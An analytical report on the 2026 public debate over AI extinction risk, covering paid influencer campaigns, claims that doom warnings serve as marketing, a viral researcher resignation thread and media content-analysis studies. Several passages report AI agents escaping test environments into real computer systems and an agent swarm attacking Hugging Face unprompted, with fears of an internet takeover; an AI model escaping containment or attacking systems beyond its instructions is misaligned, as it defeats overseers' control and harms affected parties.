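The comparison is useful, but only if the subject is settled. 4gravitons says that people don't worry about bias in children's television because its topics aren't new. Children's television teaches settled subjects such as the alphabet, but experts disagree sharply about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A video that explains how companies train chatbots is close to teaching, but one that tells viewers they will probably die takes a side, so viewers have more reason to want to know who paid for it.

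American law only partly ensures that audiences know who paid for a message. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, tells people who are paid to endorse a product to disclose it clearly, but an opinion about AI policy is not obviously a product. The Federal Election Commission doesn't require influencers to say that a political campaign has paid them. YouTube requires creators to tick a box if a video includes a paid promotion, but the resulting general notice doesn't identify the sponsor.

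### Money from the other side

In spring 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was paying influencers to praise American AI. The group is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The offer for a single TikTok video was reportedly $5,000. Huxiu puts the political money behind the campaign at more than $140 million, over a hundred times the yearly budget of the Future of Life Institute's accelerator. Most of that money is for politics in general, though, and Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* points out that the institute itself received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

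Build American AI's campaign used fear as well as optimism. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, it encouraged influencers to warn that China's progress could endanger American jobs, private data and national security. The campaign gave people something other than AI doom to fear and presented faster American development as the remedy.

Rafael (2026), who reposted the Wired report, gives two examples. Megan Linke, who usually posts about family life and youth sport, explained on Instagram how AI helps her stay organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and jobs. Both marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. An ecologist who received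 an offer refused it.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules for technology companies, criticized the posts as undisclosed in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). In Linke and Madson's case, that is only half right. Their followers could see that somebody had paid, but not that the money came from a group with an interest in AI legislation, which was the more useful fact.

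Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* describes a report by The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, on more than 80 right-wing influencers on X. The watchdog believes they took money to promote articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". It traced the links in their posts to Urban Legend, an influencer-marketing company. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, though one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. The evidence is circumstantial, and Cybernews notes that nothing conclusively ties Nvidia to the campaign.

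The Midas Project also has a side in the argument. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse writes that the group employs him to make YouTube videos, the first about AI and extinction. This doesn't undermine the links the group traced, which other people can check, but it means the group pays for persuasion, as do those it accuses.

### The charge that doom sells AI

Many critics think the companies building AI are the real beneficiaries of AI doom. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues this in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). AI companies need vast amounts of capital, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Serazio argues that to justify such a price, they have to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Warnings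 that AI could wipe out civilisation make it sound that powerful, and easily able to handle routine work such as email. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, and he doesn't accuse the people giving the warnings of lying.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is harsher about the companies' motives. He accuses them of "doom trolling", meaning that they solemnly describe the damage their products will do while acting as if they could do nothing about it. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes several technology executives and consultants who agree with him. One of them, Chongwei Chen, a software executive, says he has heard executives call their own posts about AI safety "investor catnip". That would be direct evidence of a motive, but he doesn't name the executives. Newport's best point is that we would expect a drug company to stop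 making a new pill if it thought the pill might kill everyone, so an AI company that carries on invites the suspicion that it doesn't believe its own warning.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent two decades studying how people talk about technology, criticises both donors and journalists. She argues in Freethink that three rich men, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for the growth of hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI, and that journalists who quote those organisations seldom mention it. She wants reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, though she doesn't ask them to reject the warnings. Her request is reasonable whether or not AI is dangerous, and it applies equally to praise for AI, such as a mother's Instagram post praising American AI.

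The charge explains why companies talk about doom only if the warnings make AI look powerful, that impression attracts money, and the resulting regulation hurts competitors more than the companies themselves.

The warnings probably do make AI look powerful. Huxiu gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic announced that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and offered access to its model to twelve organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The page that carried the warning also listed a price of $125 for every million tokens, or pieces of words, that the model wrote. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use, and the danger was mainly hacking, where a model that is good at attacking systems is also good at defending them. Extinction is harder to turn into a selling point, because a customer who believes that a model might deceive its owner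 has a good reason not to give it access to their accounts.

Companies also don't seem to use extinction in paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. The commercials showed AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If fear sold subscriptions, some company would presumably have used it in a commercial.

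Serazio's argument that warnings attract investors relies mainly on timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing more powerful AI, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Musk announced a new AI company less than four months later. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and had millions of users, which gave investors an obvious reason to spend that had nothing to do with warnings. Investors also have to weigh the promise of a powerful product against the chance that governments will restrict it.

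Some critics argue that only a few large companies could afford to follow strict safety rules. Matt Aubin, an investigator whom Moneywise interviewed, says that presenting AI as a threat to civilisation "conveniently freezes out smaller competitors". The blogger fromjason argues that Hank Green's videos repeat what chief executives tell Congress, and that the aim is to kill off open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter. Strict rules could shut out smaller developers. If a licence cost $10 million, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a company of five people would go out of business.

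Whether the charge describes what companies are doing depends on the rule. The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would destroy the main business of the largest companies first. The charge fits better when a company gives a frightening warning and then supports a modest rule it already follows.

### The replies

Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a group that tries to limit regulation, and people associated with it use "doomer" as an insult. This spending would be an expensive mistake if fear of extinction were good for business across the industry, so it counts against the idea that the industry wants the public to be frightened. OpenAI has recently distanced itself from the group.

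But the companies don't all have the same interests. The super PACs say that safety rules would favour Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their competitors. Two of the donors Weiss-Blatt names, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were major funders of the AI safety movement and early investors in Anthropic. This is the most concrete financial link between the warnings and a company that might profit from them. It doesn't show that either man funds the warnings to help his investment, and a serious slowdown would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

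Another reply is that some people who sound the alarm lose money by doing so. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there vested, though he still owns equity in OpenAI, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Robert O'Callahan gave up a job at Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought progress was already too fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if companies wanted to spread fear for profit, they wouldn't discourage employees from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees wouldn't feel they had to resign before doing so.

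This is good evidence that the warnings are not a coordinated marketing campaign. It is weaker evidence against Serazio's argument, because a resignation can impress investors whatever the employee intended. A company might also welcome a measured essay about the danger from its chief executive but object when a junior researcher describes it without permission. Former employees who give up a salary can still gain attention, book contracts or jobs at nonprofits whose donations depend on people staying worried.

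The alarm has also caused the companies trouble. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed heated talk from "doomers" when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Both men have an interest in discrediting the warnings, so their claims don't prove what caused the hostility. But Serazio, who has no such interest, also calls AI deeply unpopular. If doom is a sales pitch, it has not worked on the general public, although it could still work on the far fewer people who make billion-dollar investments.

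Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he does worry that many people in the movement are too friendly with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the money and friendships would weaken the remedies the movement proposes without making its warnings louder.

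## Why did one resignation post draw 150 million views when earlier warnings did not?

The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views. In September 2026, seven short posts on X by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views in about a day. He was 27 and had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. Few people outside those companies had heard of him. Better-known researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023, to much smaller audiences.

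### Five days in September

Coxon posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September. The copy in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, is marked 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, which was 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday in California if the time given is universal time. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted the thread.

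In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The line about everyone dying came in the third post, where he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which prints the thread in Turkish, includes his explanation of why such people carry on. He wrote that many at OpenAI haven't taken the danger to heart, while people at Anthropic understand it but think they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

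Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another part of his reply, where he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The article appeared at 7:33 a.m. UTC on Wednesday, so Hubinger had replied within about seven and a half hours of the thread.

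On Wednesday 9 September the post's view count passed 100 million, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* put it at over 115 million. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Marks wrote that more senior people in AI companies tend to be more worried. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon that day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

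By Thursday afternoon the post had more than 150 million views, and the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who rarely agrees with Sanders, called the risk "scary as hell". The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning at a defence conference in Washington. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he called this sort of thinking a "doom loop" and said the message put everyone's fears into one well-written tweet. Michael was not neutral about Anthropic, because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company and moving its classified work elsewhere.

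On Saturday 12 September, when the post had 167 million views, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By then the post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, and growth had almost stopped. About two-thirds of the views had come by Wednesday. The post drew one like for every 214 views, compared with one for every 620 for Matt Shumer's essay on jobs, so it probably got a stronger reaction from its readers as well as a larger audience.

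Several reports counted these views as people. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so if the average viewer saw the post twice, 169 million views would mean about 85 million people, many of them outside the United States.

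### Did the post cause Amodei's essay?

The essay came out four days after the thread and made some of the same points, so many readers took it as a reply. It is 3,800 words long and doesn't name Coxon, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind, both of which predate the thread. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He was also alarmed that the swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without anyone telling it to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

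Other people in the industry were already discussing a slowdown. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. When Sam Altman endorsed the essay, he said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. Coxon argued in the thread that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. The attack may therefore have led to both the thread and the essay.

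The thread could still have affected when the essay appeared or how urgently Amodei wrote it. His head of alignment science had just said publicly that there was no plan, which gave him a good reason to publish one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls the timing "impeccable" because Coxon had already prepared the public for the message. Dated drafts of the essay would help settle the question, but none are public. The available evidence is stronger for an effect on timing than for one on content.

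Coxon and Amodei also disagreed less about remedies than some commentators claimed. Paddo contrasts Coxon's mention of a temporary ban on improving AI models with Amodei's statement that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. That is a real difference, but Coxon first expressed optimism about agreements between companies, which are also the second step of Amodei's plan, and then said a ban might be necessary to prevent a global race. On CNN, Amodei made the resignation sound gentler than it was by quoting Coxon as calling Anthropic the most responsible company. The thread opened by saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

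### The earlier warnings

Coxon's post far outperformed the resignations that people most often compare it with.

| Researcher | Left | Warning | Views | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | No comparable count, because he spoke to a newspaper | ChatGPT was five months old and still a novelty |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Altman's firing and return had made OpenAI look like a boardroom drama |
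| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Opinion was turning against data centres |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days | AI agents had recently escaped from tests |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an analysis in Fortune. Fortune says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story and an editor verified the information. Several other outlets confirm the article's count of over 100 million for Coxon. Paddo gives similar figures for Leike and Sharma but links to Fortune's coverage, so this may not be independent confirmation. Other details in the article are less reliable. Lichtenberg links Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe to his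 departure in 2023, but Hinton gave that range in later interviews. The article reports more than 1,100 signatures on the July letter, while The Next Web reports roughly 1,400, though people may have signed between the two reports.

Errors of this size hardly matter because the gap is so large. Even if Leike's post had three times as many views as Fortune reports, Coxon's would still have had about nine times as many.

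### What was different this time?

Coxon's wording was blunter than his predecessors', which probably helped, but blunt warnings had circulated for years without drawing attention on this scale. Coxon told readers that they might die, and roughly when. Leike's earlier post, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, complained about a company's priorities, which a reader could take as an office dispute. But the one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in 2023 also named extinction, and so did the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

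Paddo attributes the post's reach to confirmation by people still working at Anthropic. Readers can easily dismiss one employee's claim about what colleagues privately believe, but that is much harder once Hubinger, the head of alignment science, agrees and puts a number on it. Axios likewise reports that his reply made the warning vastly more explosive. The reply came early enough to have driven much of the growth in views, but he may also have replied because the post was already spreading. Hourly view counts from before and after his reply would help distinguish these explanations. Paddo also says that earlier resignations met with silence from the company, which overstates the contrast. In 2024 Altman publicly said Leike was right that OpenAI had more to do, though he was committing to more work on safety, not agreeing that his product might kill everyone.

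According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon told Wired that his warning broke through because AI agents had escaped that summer from the closed environments where companies test them. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got into real computer systems. This explanation fits the table well, since Hinton, Leike and Sharma all spoke before the escapes. It fits the July letter less well. More than 1,000 insiders signed that letter after the OpenAI escape, some far more senior than Coxon, but it didn't cause a comparable stir. Perhaps its request for tools to pace development was too dry to frighten anyone, and a warning had to be blunter to spread widely, even after the incidents.

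Lichtenberg gives more weight to existing anger over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The article cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents reportedly blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. People who already resent an industry may be quick to share a post that accuses it of recklessness. But opinion had begun to turn by the time Sharma resigned, and his post still drew fewer views than Leike's had two years before. Resentment can also make people distrust a warning from inside the industry. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics of AI who dismissed Coxon's warning as one more attempt by the companies to scare them.

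Coxon's personal sacrifice can't explain the first wave of views, because the post had already passed 100 million when he disclosed it. He told Axios on Wednesday that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The disclosure may have made him more credible afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024, but his departure drew much less attention.

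Publicity also helped. Besides the Wall Street Journal story, three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes, and Coxon gave several interviews. Critics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. Paddo considers it an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Either way, many well-organised launches reach only a few thousand people, so publicity explains the post's first readers better than its 169 million views.

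In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economist Noah Smith says he doesn't know why this resignation went viral and others didn't. He suggests that the news that AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics may also have contributed. One enormous success and a handful of comparisons are too little evidence to measure how much each cause contributed. The escapes and the insiders' replies are the strongest candidates, because they distinguish September 2026 from most of the earlier cases.

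### How much could be luck

Some of the difference may come down to chance, such as who happened to see the post first. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this idea with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people chose from the same 48 unknown songs on a website. The researchers split some of them into eight separate groups and showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck made a large difference for most songs.

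In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modeled how this can happen even among sensible people. People in an information cascade copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their private evidence.

Suppose a warning is either sound or unsound, and people decide one after another whether to endorse it. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. If their own evidence and the earlier choices balance out, they follow their own evidence.

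The first person, Ann, has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Ben sees her choice and makes the same one if his evidence agrees with it. If his evidence disagrees, he has a tie and follows his own. Their choices therefore show what each of them privately thought. If both endorse the warning and Carla's evidence suggests it is unsound, she counts two against one and endorses it anyway. Dev knows that Carla would have endorsed it whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he endorses the warning regardless of his own evidence, and so does everyone after him.

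The cascade starts once one side has a lead of two. Ann and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The rest of the time they disagree, which cancels out, and the next two people start again. The chance that the eventual cascade is right is therefore

0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

About 16% of the time, everyone ends up copying a mistake. The crowd does better than one person, who is right 70% of the time, but its accuracy stops improving once the copying begins, so even the millionth endorsement adds no information to the first two. If 101 people wrote down their own view before seeing anyone else's, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

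A cascade can also stop a warning from spreading. If Ann and Ben had both ignored the warning, Carla would have ignored it too, even if her own evidence supported it. The reactions of the first few readers can make one post spread and an equally good one fail, which may partly explain the different responses to Leike and Sharma.

The model leaves out much of what happens on X, including that people share posts they don't believe and that the platform's software selects what they see. Sharma's post had about 200 views for each repost and Coxon's had about 1,030. The counts are rough and cover different periods, but the gap suggests that much of the traffic to Coxon's post came from something other than reposts by ordinary users, such as X's recommendations, news links or a few very large accounts.

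### When repetition makes a claim believable

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Each news report or conversation about a danger makes it easier to recall, which makes it seem more likely and gets more people talking about it. People with doubts may add to the effect by keeping quiet, or even expressing alarm, to avoid looking callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also describe activists who try to start this process on purpose.

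In the week after the thread, a person could hear about extinction from Coxon, Hubinger, a senator, a singer and a worried friend. Most of them were reacting to the same post, but hearing from so many people could easily make the evidence seem to be growing.

Paddo prefers Zvi Mowshowitz's term for the episode, a "preference cascade", in which people who already hold a view in private start admitting it once enough others have. The term fits the researchers better than the public. If Marks and Benton had been worried for years, their posts were new evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, not just copies of Coxon's. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since colleagues share much of their information and many of their assumptions.

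None of this shows whether AI will kill anyone. The 84% in the example assumes that each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. If people's hunches about extinction are right only half the time, so is the cascade, and if they are right 40% of the time, the cascade is right about 31% of the time. Nobody knows which figure applies. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, repetition makes true and false warnings more believable in the same way. As Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. It doesn't make the claim less credible either, so calling the reaction a panic doesn't refute it.

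Lichtenberg also uses the Overton window to describe what happened in politics. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the 1990s. At any time, politicians can safely support only some of the possible positions on an issue, and that range moves as people get used to ideas that once seemed extreme. A conservative Republican calling extinction risk scary is reasonable evidence that the range had moved. Sanders's bill is weaker evidence, because he was already drafting it before Coxon posted. The term also describes the change without explaining it, since the only sign that the window has moved is that politicians have started saying new things.

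### "So what do we do about it?"

Journalists most often complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, says that a friend who covers arts and culture asked in a group chat what to do about the coming apocalypse, and that Coxon's thread didn't answer her question. He named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and he included no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he revealed no secret information about either company.

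He did suggest remedies, contrary to the complaint that he offered none. In his sixth post he suggested agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the seventh he asked researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions". But he didn't say who would enforce a ban, how long it would last or what would count as a breach, and his advice to AI researchers is of little use to an arts reporter.

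Coxon largely concedes that he had no secrets to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. When Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he told Time that the term was "kind of insane", since anyone could look up what the chief executives had said in public.

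That is a fair answer to Krietzberg. Coxon was objecting to a race, and leaked emails about one broken rule would not have proved or disproved his case. It is a weaker answer to Lorenz, because Coxon also claimed that senior people hide their fear from the press. That claim is about particular people and private conversations, and he gave no names or examples. Hubinger and Marks then supplied some of the support Coxon had left out. Forlini concedes that the lack of detail may even have helped, because it let other researchers speak up without having to prove anything.

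Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026) argues that Coxon could have done more good by staying at Anthropic and pressing his concerns there. That seems doubtful, because he had been there four months and didn't work on safety. He accepted that one resignation would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He told Wired that he might write independent commentary like *AI 2027*, or work for an organisation that audits AI companies.

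## How do news media and video platforms portray AI risk?

Researchers who counted articles and videos from before September 2026 found that extinction took up only a small part of the coverage of AI. Three weeks after Jacob Coxon's thread, a columnist complained in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that there was "scarcely a single news website or cable show" that hadn't taken up AI doom. Many readers probably had the same impression, but it may be unreliable because people remember alarming headlines better than dull ones.

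### How researchers measure coverage

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, collect the articles about AI, and answer the same questions about each one. These questions, called a coding scheme, might cover whether an article mentions human extinction, whether it stresses benefits or drawbacks, and whom it quotes. The results show what outlets published, but only an experiment can show whether the coverage changed anyone's mind.

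The choice of news outlets and search terms affects a study's results. Most studies use well-known newspapers, although many people get their news from television or their phones. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) searched for "artificial intelligence" in full because "AI" also picked up authors' initials, so it missed articles that used only the abbreviation.

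Two people who read the same article may answer differently, so researchers have several coders read some of the same articles and compare their answers. A simple percentage can make the coders look better than they are. Suppose two coders read 100 articles, each finds extinction in five, and they agree on only two of those. They also agree that 92 articles don't mention it, so they agree 94% of the time, but mostly because extinction is rare. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, compares the coders' disagreement with what chance would produce. Two coders who each answered "yes" to a random 5% of articles would disagree about 9.5% of the time. These two disagree 6% of the time, so alpha is

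1 − 6 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 0.37.

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. Researchers commonly look for 0.8 or more.

Researchers can code only a few hundred or a few thousand articles by hand. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 mainstream media articles on generative AI, too many for a team to read. For collections this large, researchers use software and test it against a sample that people have coded. They measure recall, the share of relevant articles that the software finds, and precision, the share of the articles it selects that are relevant.

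If 70 out of 1,000 articles mention extinction, a program that searches for them with 70% recall and 65% precision would find 49 and wrongly add 26 others, for a total of 75. That total is nearly right, but about a third of the articles counted don't mention extinction. A researcher comparing countries or newspapers could easily draw wrong conclusions from these results.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

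Worry about losing control of AI was growing in the press well before chatbots became popular. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage. Articles about AI became much more common after 2009 and were more often optimistic than pessimistic. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that the study also found growing concern about loss of control, alongside hopes for AI in healthcare.

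Nguyen and Hekman (2024) used software to identify frames in 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Media interest in AI nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, and the coverage became more critical and more political. But Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen note in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) that English-language media mostly presented AI in terms of its benefits until ChatGPT came out.

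Their own study covers 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, with intercoder reliability (alpha) generally above 0.8. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

That lead depends on the Journal, which supplied nearly half of the articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in the Times and 29% in the Post, both of which stressed costs more often than benefits. If each newspaper counted equally, the lead would shrink from about nine points to under two.

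Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the coverage contained more caution than hype, but the caution was mostly about whether AI worked. More than half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. The Times, for example, described IBM's Watson, once a famous AI system, as a lesson in hype and hubris. About 9% of articles mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control. Only a few mentioned a threat to human existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses.

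The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. A Washington Post opinion piece about a Google chatbot was one of the few exceptions to the sober tone, warning that people "might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

This kind of caution is almost the opposite of an AI doom narrative. Readers who learn that AI systems are clumsy and oversold have less reason to fear an AI takeover. So when a study finds that press coverage is critical of AI, that does not necessarily mean the coverage is fearful.

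### Who gets quoted

Zai and colleagues studied who gets to interpret AI in the news. They collected 2,594 articles from eight newspapers, a quality paper and a tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles ran from November 2020 to mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Eleven coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them and recorded who put it forward. The team also used software to identify the people and organisations in the coverage, and its results were very different from the coders'.

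| Speaker | Share when people coded | Share when software coded |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, whether or not the person was arguing anything about AI. A president who opens a robotics laboratory would count, even if the article never quotes him about AI. Journalists seldom name themselves in their own articles, so the software missed most of the interpretations they supplied. The hand count is more believable because the coders recorded who made each argument. Excluding journalists, business supplied about 36% of the interpretations in the hand count and scientists about 31%.

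The coders' and the software's results also differed on tone. Both showed that articles most often presented AI as a matter of progress, but within those passages the coders classified most positions as favourable, while the software classified most as unfavourable. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software handling context poorly. Someone who had only the automated results could have described the same newspapers as gloomy and dominated by politicians.

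The study is less useful on AI doom because its coding scheme combines apocalyptic and euphoric views of AI in a single frame, "boon and bane". Campaigners, citizens and other members of civil society who used that frame were more often apocalyptic than euphoric. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric.

In the three American dailies, tone varied with the sources quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies leaned towards costs, by 56% to 31%, though there were only 32 such articles. Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired after a dispute over its AI, was one such source years before Coxon.

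This doesn't show that developers talk journalists into optimism, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the company, while one covering a scandal will look for a former employee. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still stressed costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

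### What changed after ChatGPT

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure "AI anxiety" in headlines, a subtler quality than whether the news is good or bad. They use the term for the unsettled feeling that a headline conveys when it presents AI as a kind of alien, independent of people and hard to understand. They collected 1,682 headlines from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, using one national and one regional newspaper each from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They removed false matches, such as headlines in which "Bard" meant Shakespeare and not Google's chatbot.

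Their index combines nine features of a headline. Among other things, a headline scores higher if AI is the subject of the sentence, if AI does something that people normally do, or if it is phrased as a question or refers to the future. It scores lower if it names real people, places or organisations. Sanguinetti and Palomo also used the language model GPT-4o to check for negative scenarios, including an uprising and people becoming obsolete, two of the fears in the British survey *Scary Robots*.

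They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds features that tend to rise and fall together and merges them into a few scores. They added three of these scores and put the total on a scale from 0 to 10.

After ChatGPT's launch, the number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 to 1,409. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, but by a smaller margin. The anxiety index rose by about 11% overall, falling by 7% in the national newspapers and rising by 61% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that the regional newspapers were less prepared for a subject that many of them had rarely covered.

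The regional figure probably exaggerates the change in tone. Four of the five regional newspapers had increases of between 16% and 59%, and the fifth, Ouest France, published few headlines about AI. La Voz de Galicia, which had the calmest headlines in the study, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines from before ChatGPT but only about a third of those from afterwards. If the regional figure is an average over all headlines, much of the increase may have come from newspapers with more anxious headlines starting to cover AI.

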